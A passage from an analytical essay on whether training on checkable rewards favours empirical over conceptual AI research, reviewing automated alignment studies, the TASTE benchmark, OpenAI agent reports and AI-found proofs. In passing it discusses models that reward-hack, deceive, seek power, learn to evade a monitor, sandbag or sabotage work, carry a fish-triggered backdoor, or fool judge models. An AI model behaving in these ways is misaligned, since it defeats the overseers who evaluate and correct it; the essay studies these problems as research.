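Anthropic's follow-up, published in August 2026, covered more problems and guarded more carefully against gaming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Each kind had between three and five benchmarks. If a model scores $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed is

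$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

The agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares, so they had to improve on every benchmark to do well. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on a third scores 32%, while the arithmetic mean would be 55%.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started with a survey of published methods, and each new method got about half an hour of training on one GPU. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed the following shares of the gap:

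| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
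| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These gains generalised more consistently than those in the April study. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents optimised for only one did not generalise. Much of the human contribution was therefore choosing the failures and finding good ways to measure them.

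The study also included a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from an automated audit, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score on that same audit, so they don't show that its model behaved almost as well as the released one in general.

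#### Comparison with human ideas

For seven of the failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of trying many things and measuring each one.

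Most of the agents' ideas were not new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Sycophancy was also the failure they reduced least. A lack of originality may not explain this, because the human ideas for sycophancy were no more original, with a novelty score of 36 from a judge model, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method. When the team required agents to propose something more novel, the winning method scored 64 for novelty and did at least as well on the benchmarks, but it did worse than the conventional method in a separate audit using open-ended conversations. For power seeking, the more novel method did much better in the audit.

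Starting the agents from a human idea did not change the results, even when five agents each started from a different idea. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a great deal. The August agents used a newer model and could draw on a survey of published methods, and either difference could have made human directions less useful. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

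Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. An agent also can't use a benchmark to work on a failure that nobody has noticed yet, because no benchmark for it exists.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can decide which AI safety experiments are worth running. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, modelled on projects from an Anthropic fellowship in which one or two people work for four months. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. In the resulting benchmark, a model reads two proposals and predicts which one a researcher preferred.

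All of the proposals are for empirical research. One would measure whether an AI system running under a monitor learns things about the monitor that help it avoid detection, and someone could run that experiment and get an answer. TASTE therefore doesn't test conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. A low score is evidence of weak research judgement, and experimental work also requires good judgement.

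#### How far the researchers agreed

Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher only with the two in the other pair, so that discussion within a pair couldn't inflate the figure. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the first researcher reported strong confidence.

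Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 53% beforehand and 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. Before discussion, counting only the confident comparisons raised agreement slightly, to 59%. The larger improvement required both discussion and strong confidence, and fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence.

Agreement rates can make judges look worse than they are. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, every researcher picks it with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

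$$a = p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. So researchers with useful judgement can still agree only slightly more often than chance.

These accuracies are only illustrative. A strongly confident researcher is probably more accurate than the researcher they are compared with. If the confident researcher is right 90% of the time, the other needs to be right only 72.5% of the time for them to agree 68% of the time. Researchers may also share mistaken assumptions, and so agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

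In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. An experiment could settle many of the factual disagreements, but not disagreements about how much novelty should count.

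#### How the models did

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. This estimate may be slightly too low, because it often combines one person's score for the first proposal with someone else's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

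The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most of the others had agreement rates statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent tests. The study covered models released up to August 2026, so it excludes newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even the 60% could be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is between a third and a half. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. In a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time, longer reasoning raised its result from 46% to 58%. This makes pure luck less likely, though both versions used the same pairs.

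Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than the 9 expected from guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of their poor performance therefore seems to come from following the prompt too closely, a habit that developers might be able to train away.

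Nobody has carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers were right. LM2LM could score its proposals by experiment only because they all had the same goal, a lower validation loss. The TASTE proposals have different goals, so even if someone ran them all, people would still have to decide which results mattered most.

### Predicting the rest of a paper

Published papers offer another standard for judging a model's plans. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a study from July 2026, used four recent papers on AI safety. It left in each paper's main finding and removed the follow-up experiments, which rule out other explanations, extend the result or investigate its cause. Seven models then proposed up to 64 experiments per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of them matched the missing ones. Each model made four attempts, and the last two columns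 show averages:

| Paper | Missing experiments | Found by at least one model | Best model | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The results varied more between papers than between models. The hardest paper, *Conditional Misalignment*, starts from models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. These models pass ordinary safety tests but give harmful answers when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The models being evaluated predicted the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportion of bad recipes. The other five experiments concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely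 to show it when not asked. No model made the connection to inoculation prompting. After seeing one of these experiments, three models sometimes proposed a close variation, but none found the two least obvious experiments in 35 attempts.

This could show a lack of insight, but a good researcher might also have taken a different direction. Some of the models' other suggestions were reasonable, such as varying how closely a prompt relates to fish to see whether the harmful answers depend on exact words or on the general subject. The scoring gives no credit for a good experiment that the paper's researchers didn't run.

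Asking for 64 proposals also makes it less important to choose well. When the models could make only four, GPT-5.5 found an average of 2.2 of the 8 missing experiments from *Model Spec Midtraining*, and Fable 5 found 0.2. These figures are more relevant for someone who can run only a few experiments. With 64 proposals, the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers, but such differences between models are weak evidence with so few papers and attempts.

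The check for memorised papers was also unreliable. It flagged two models as having memorised *Alignment Pretraining*, so the study left them out of the combined count of 7. A reader pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before the paper. The study's author agreed that the check was poor, and both the author and the reader now think it unlikely that any of the models had memorised the papers.

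### Progress that users don't notice

Models can also improve at research for years before their work becomes good enough to use. One researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduces an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. The experiment needs a judge that recognises a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and two players who take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear all at once when attempts were scored only as successes or failures. But the researcher had also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

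Some of the earlier failed attempts, by GPT-4.1 and o3, came close to success. The program looked mostly right but lacked a minus sign on the dishonest player's turns, so the two players cooperated instead of competing. For someone who needed a working program, these attempts were as unusable as GPT-3's nonsense.

The researcher argues that the same could be happening with research ideas if people reject every proposal that needs major changes. The argument also applies to training with RLVR. The task would have seemed unsuitable in 2023, but once models wrote partly correct programs, the same list of requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

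A run of useless outputs doesn't prove that nothing is improving, but that doesn't mean research judgement is improving. Anyone who understands the 2018 experiment can list what a correct program needs, but no one has a similar list for a good research question. TASTE comes closer to measuring gradual progress, since a model's accuracy could rise slowly from 50% towards 77%. Scores show no clear rise among models released between October 2025 and August 2026, but each has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the benchmark would probably miss a five-point improvement.

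### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of researchers' everyday work, so AI companies' records of their own work are useful even though the companies have a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

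People still supplied most of the direction. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI also wrote that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In November, OpenAI published a second report with new estimates of how often agents succeed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

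| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code for inference and serving | not given | 25% (August–October) |

Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

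In the last two rows, the agents succeeded at only a quarter of the inference and serving tasks but at more than three quarters of the monitoring tasks, where they had to notice that something was going wrong. These results don't fit a simple rule that models do best where checking is easiest. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, and programs can check much of this work, for example by comparing the new code's answers with the old code's and measuring its speed. Greenblatt, by contrast, estimated that models had their longest time horizons on easily checked software.

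The serving tasks may have been longer or harder, since the published figures don't compare tasks of equal length. Some results may also be hard for an agent to test, such as whether a program that works on one machine still works when thousands of people use it at once. Either way, whether a program could check the result is a poor guide to whether today's agents will succeed. The ten alignment failures also support this, because all of them had automatic scores and the share of the gap closed still ranged from 26% to 96%.

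OpenAI's success rates don't measure research judgement separately, but its interviews with researchers covered it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas the report sampled from GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Pretraining suits agents, though, because experiments can score their ideas, as in LM2LM.

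Estimates of the overall effect on AI development have a similar limitation. The Rundown AI also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Research with less clearly defined goals may not have sped up as much.

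## Whether the training favours empirical over conceptual research

The argument that RLVR favours empirical research has four premises:

1. A model's skill grows fastest where the reward is cheap and accurate.
2. Empirical research offers such a reward.
3. Conceptual research does not.
4. Skills learned on checkable tasks transfer too weakly to conceptual research to make up the difference.

The conclusion is about what the training causes, and a gap between the two kinds of research wouldn't prove it. Models could be worse at philosophy than at machine learning because philosophy is harder for everyone. Carlsmith thinks humanity's own record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker in conceptual fields than in the sciences. A direct test would measure one model at both kinds of research before and after RLVR, as a percentile among human researchers. If $E$ is its percentile in empirical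 research and $C$ its percentile in conceptual research, the bias of the training is

$$(E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

A model that rose from the 10th to the 60th percentile in empirical research and from the 5th to the 15th in conceptual research would show a bias of 40 percentile points towards empirical research. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement, so for now the argument depends on its premises.

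There is good evidence that models tend to improve faster at skills whose rewards are accurate and easy to compute, most clearly from the rise in mathematics scores. But such rewards don't guarantee fast improvement. Models still lagged at reading furniture instructions, and Anthropic's agents reduced some alignment failures far more than others, although a program could grade all of these tasks. Models also got better at writing stories when trained with a judge model, whose rewards are much less accurate than a proof checker's.

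### New ideas in AI-generated proofs

The simplest form of the argument is that training on checked answers makes models good at calculating and running experiments, but people still have to come up with the ideas. Mathematics is a good test because mathematicians work mostly by thinking, yet a proof can be checked.

#### The unit distance problem

If we place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of 5. Four lie along its row or column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into 1, which gives about $6n$ pairs. At a distance of 65, a typical point has 36 such neighbours, but the grid must be much larger for most points to have all of them. In 1946 Paul Erdős used this idea to get $n^{1+c/\log\log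 n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof. We can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with numbers from richer systems called number fields. Each field has a degree, which is 2 for Erdős's grid, and the proof lets the degree grow. A field of degree $2f$ gives at most $A^f$ points and roughly $B^f$ unit distances, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and $B$ is larger. The exponent is therefore about

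$$\frac{\log B^f}{\log A^f}=\frac{\log B}{\log A}>1$$

however large $f$ becomes.

Number theorists already had most of what the proof needed. They knew that suitable fields existed, and had used similar ones to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow in this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, explains that people had missed this step because any single field gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

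OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions, and the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. The mathematicians then simplified the argument, partly by using one prime number where the model had used many, and pointed out earlier work that the model's paper should have cited. Their short proof gives an exponent of only about $1+6\times10^{-38}$, but Sawin has since raised it to 1.014.

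At least one other model could reach the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central construction in its draft. The system worked for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying its failed attempts and objections forward. However, the team ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew the problem was within reach.

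Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the mathematicians' paper, first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, he reasoned, while a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If $k$ bits of hints are enough for an expert to finish in time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

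$$2^k+t$$

because someone without the hints might have to search all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits correspond to about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits to about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needed fairly few. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem needed many more, because it brought in several surprising ideas.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

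A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, we can easily find a solution by guessing one value and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that when a few rules may fail, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. If he is right, the standard approximation methods are already the best possible for many practical optimisation problems, unless that class of problems turns out to have efficient algorithms.

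OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a version that the proof checker Lean accepts. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, which writes a value as a long, redundant string so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few positions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the AI's proof introduces a completely new code through a recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two codes familiar to specialists.

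This result is harder to explain as a lucky search than the unit distance disproof, because it is a proof and depends on a mathematical object that specialists hadn't seen before. We can't yet say how many hints an expert would have needed, because when Aaronson wrote, people had understood almost none of the proofs OpenAI released that month. Moshkovitz couldn't read the paper without help from AI. She also thought there might be a more natural proof using a known code.

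The new code came from the model, although people had posed the problem and built the surrounding theory, and some were still making progress on it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct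 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge released no readable paper with the proof, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they knew which ideas had proved it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Terence Tao's first impression that the proof draws on large parts of modern number theory and geometry. Rubinstein (2026) gives a partial guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about sums over powers of primes and two smaller estimates, then reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements that the guide doesn't yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. Five days after the first Lean version, a second appeared with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the first one's length. The shorter version should help people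 who want to find the central idea.

Alpöge contributed far more to the Riemann proof than people did in the other two cases. Torres points to the contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. Alpöge himself says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Unique Games proof is better evidence that a model can invent something new without much help, though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. A smaller result about primes is also useful evidence, because an expert has already assessed its idea. After a research version of Claude made progress on the distribution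 of primes in August 2026, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to supply one.

#### The part of mathematics that a proof checker ignores

A verifier only has to check whether a finished proof is correct, not whether the new code or unusual family of number fields used in it was a good idea. If the idea makes correct proofs more likely, reinforcement learning can still reward it, just as it rewards sound reasoning on school problems. Training can therefore produce new concepts, provided that they lead to something a program or a person can check. The important distinction is between checkable and uncheckable claims, and both experiment and thought can produce checkable ones. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything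 you can definitely test".

It is less certain how much of the invention came from RLVR, since neither company has published what its model trained on. OpenAI describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it did not train specifically for mathematics. Pretraining on a wide range of text and heavy computation at run time may explain part of the success. Thomas Bloom, another contributor to the mathematicians' paper, emphasises the model's patience and its knowledge of technical tools from distant fields.

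Mathematicians also make judgements that Lean can't check, such as whether a definition is worth adopting or a proof explains why a theorem is true. Bloom asks whether the unit distance disproof taught us anything new about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory matters more to such questions than people had thought, but it introduced no powerful new tools in geometry. Daniel Litt, also writing in Alon and colleagues' paper, points out that many mathematicians in his field work on long research programmes, while the best autonomous AI results had come from going through lists of stated problems. Inventing a concept to prove a given theorem is a different skill from deciding which theorems a field should try to prove.

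A formal check of a proof can leave the written explanation unchecked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. Lean had checked only the formal proof, so the check was no evidence that the written one was sound.

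### Empirical research without a cheap check

Only some empirical research offers a cheap, accurate reward. In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt reviews AI research at a leading company and finds that little of it is easy and cheap to verify. The exceptions include writing a faster version of a program from an exact specification, building well-defined internal tools, and trying out prompts when a good benchmark exists. Most machine-learning research either needs expensive experiments or depends on judgement to find the idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result.

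Companies can't afford to repeat an expensive experiment for every answer in a reinforcement learning run, so they usually give a model fewer resources during training than researchers use in their real work. Greenblatt thinks skills learned on smaller experiments might transfer fairly easily, and that training could include some experiments costing many times more than the model's own thinking. LM2LM reduces the cost by predicting most results, though so far only for small models.

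Spending more money doesn't help when people disagree about what to measure. The safety researchers in TASTE often disagreed, even though they were only choosing between ordinary experiments. Wen and colleagues add that a method that scores well in a small study may not suit a real system because it uses the hardware inefficiently or doesn't fit the existing software. These problems are empirical, but a single accuracy score doesn't measure them.

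The unchecked part can limit the whole project. Suppose a share $s$ of the working time goes on easily checked tasks, and AI does those tasks $k$ times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If 60% of a project's time goes on checkable tasks and AI does them 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.3 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the figure would rise only to 2.5. Greenblatt similarly expects that a company whose models were excellent only at easily checked software tasks would speed up moderately and then run into some other limit.

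But Greenblatt doesn't think AI needs excellent judgement to be useful. A lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would already speed things up considerably. When he tried to automate small safety projects, he often made up for the models' poor choices by having them investigate everything more thoroughly. That works when each trial is cheap, but good judgement is the main way to save money when trials are expensive. He writes that using expensive resources better than top human experts would require research taste at least equal to theirs.

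RLVR helps much more with the checkable parts of empirical research than with the judgement that surrounds them. Empirical research as a whole still has an advantage over conceptual research, because it contains many more checkable parts and because later experiments can expose bad judgement.

### Weak rewards and uncertain transfer

Some conceptual research can be rewarded too. Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, and people can agree about counterexamples even when they agree on little else. For example, many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say that she doesn't know it. A developer could reward a model for finding cases like this, using readers' verdicts as the score. Rewarding a model for finding a better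 definition would be much harder, because philosophers have argued for decades about what knowledge is.

Readers' verdicts are also easier to exploit than a proof checker. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance disproof, warns that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, but philosophers have no similar tool, and policies trained against judge models have already learned to get bad answers approved. The reward for conceptual research is therefore slower, less accurate and less safe to optimise, which is enough to put it at a disadvantage.

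There is too little evidence on transfer to support the argument. Yin and colleagues' results are evidence of weak transfer from mathematics to chat, but no one has measured transfer to conceptual research. OpenAI expects more transfer, arguing that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields should be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. These are all empirical subjects, where experiments could correct the model's mistakes. The same skills would help a philosopher too, but a coherent argument can still start from a bad premise, and training on mathematics problems gives a model little practice at questioning premises.

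I think a weaker form of the argument holds. RLVR gives a large, direct advantage to claims that can be checked, and empirical research and mathematics contain many more such claims than philosophy. Whether conceptual research stays behind depends on what else improves, and researchers disagree about that.

### Automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but he thinks empirical research can help. For alignment, he proposes that developers first automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check, then use a great deal of this automated labour to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

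Suppose researchers want to know whether AI critics help people recognise good arguments. They could take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the people judging the arguments, and have one model argue for a conclusion while another looks for mistakes. If people judged more accurately with the critic's help, the researchers could try the same method on questions without known answers. This would be an empirical study of how to do conceptual research, and AI could run thousands of variations.

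Carlsmith wants to evaluate the process that produces research as well as the research itself. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, experiments on how a model behaves when people can check its work could give evidence about how it behaves when they can't. He is somewhat reassured that companies have reasons to pay for better evaluation, since they need it for many other kinds of valuable work. But he worries that the solutions could come too late, after AI has made the development of more powerful systems much faster.

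He doubts that help from AI can always make up for a lack of expertise. For instance, he thinks it would be hard to use these methods to let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory. The plan also becomes more difficult if models deliberately hide their abilities or sabotage the work, since experiments on their behaviour would then be less reliable.

A different objection from commenters is that checking the insights an AI offers doesn't reveal the ones it misses. A safety argument might correctly cover 20 ways a system could fail but leave out the one that matters. A reviewer who checks those 20 will find nothing wrong.

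Researchers can sometimes estimate how much is missing by comparing independent attempts. If two reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ objections, with $m$ in common, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two reviewers find 20 and 15 objections, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and they have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every objection is equally easy to find. Two models with similar training may have the same blind spots, and the more they share, the more the method could underestimate how many objections remain. If their lists had 14 objections in common, the estimated total would be 21.4 and they would have found 21, so almost nothing would seem to be missing.

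Tests on old discoveries could help. They would check whether a model can find an objection that people found only later and that wasn't in its training data. Carlsmith's plan would look much worse if methods that helped people judge checkable arguments repeatedly failed on such tests. The same would be true if developers automated most empirical alignment work and experts got no better at telling good conceptual work from bad.

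### Where research judgement comes from

Greenblatt gives a reason to expect slower progress in judgement, in both empirical and conceptual research. He suggests that models get most of their judgement from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same subject, and that judgement doesn't currently generalise well between subjects. In subjects without much reinforcement learning, judgement would then improve mainly through pretraining, which he estimates is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

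If that is right, judgement in an untrained subject would take two or three years to improve as much as general AI ability does in one. This fits the weak results on TASTE, since developers probably hadn't trained models specifically to choose between research proposals. It also fits the unit distance disproof. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, noticed that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that most experts believed. He thought this might reflect good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a preference for constructions. Reasoning models get a lot of practice at mathematics, so we would expect them to make good decisions there if training in a subject improves judgement in it.

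On Greenblatt's account, the lag in philosophy need not be permanent. A company could train a model on experts' assessments of philosophical arguments, if the assessments were good enough, or build a better pretrained model. In the spring of 2026, he thought that pretraining might improve unusually fast that year and that the problem could shrink quickly.

Developers could test Greenblatt's account by giving two pretrained models of different quality the same RLVR on mathematics and code, and having experts rank their research proposals without knowing which model wrote them. Greenblatt should expect the better pretrained model to do better, and the training on mathematics and code to make little difference to either. A large improvement from the training alone, or no benefit from better pretraining, would count against his account. Comparing only finished models can't separate these effects,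 because companies change the pretraining and the reinforcement learning together.

### The design of evaluations as the bottleneck

After their agents recovered nearly all of the performance gap in the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Once people find a measure on which agents can improve without merely exploiting its flaws, the agents can do much of the remaining work. On this view, a subject lags because nobody has yet found good ways to measure progress on its questions.

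They also see a possible route to harder problems. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train a strong model on partly wrong judgements and still get work better than those judgements. That could help in philosophy, where even experts are unreliable judges. But to evaluate a method, researchers measure how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. They could measure this gap for mathematics problems but not for open questions in ethics, so they would have to trust that a method that worked in mathematics also works in ethics.

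Good measurements are also hard to design in subjects where the answers are known. In the April study, some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets still did well on the test data that the team had set aside to catch them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using several subjects during the research and entirely new datasets afterwards.

Designing an evaluation can itself be conceptual work. Measuring whether a model is manipulative requires deciding how manipulation differs from honest persuasion. Evaluating philosophical arguments would require answering some of the questions that philosophers disagree about. In such cases, the evaluation bottleneck is mostly the conceptual problem itself.

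Other results suggest that evaluation isn't the only bottleneck. Greenblatt's agents made little progress on an easily checked AI research problem, and Anthropic's agents struggled with research on sycophancy despite having several benchmarks for it. If agents kept failing on problems with trustworthy measures while people made progress on them, better evaluations wouldn't be enough.

The view also raises the question of whether research counts as a success if people cannot understand it. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding their agents' ideas than they would have spent finding such ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward only outcomes, and warn that science could become "merely hill-climbing" without understanding. They suggest training models to produce work that people can follow. The problem can be severe, as with the first version of the Riemann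 proof, which was correct but far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians can still rely on such a proof because Lean has checked it, but an argument in philosophy that nobody could follow would have no value as evidence.

### Whether general ability will close the gap

Some people expect conceptual work to improve along with everything else. Gowers wrote in May 2026 that he saw no reason for AI to stop at problem-solving. In a footnote, he guessed that it would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. A proof checker can't grade these skills, so he was predicting progress in areas where the obvious reward isn't available.

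He had also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that mathematicians couldn't dismiss as easier than expected. The Unique Games proof came less than five months later, which is a good reason to take his other guess seriously. But the proof isn't direct evidence for that guess, because Khot had stated the problem precisely long before the model worked on it.

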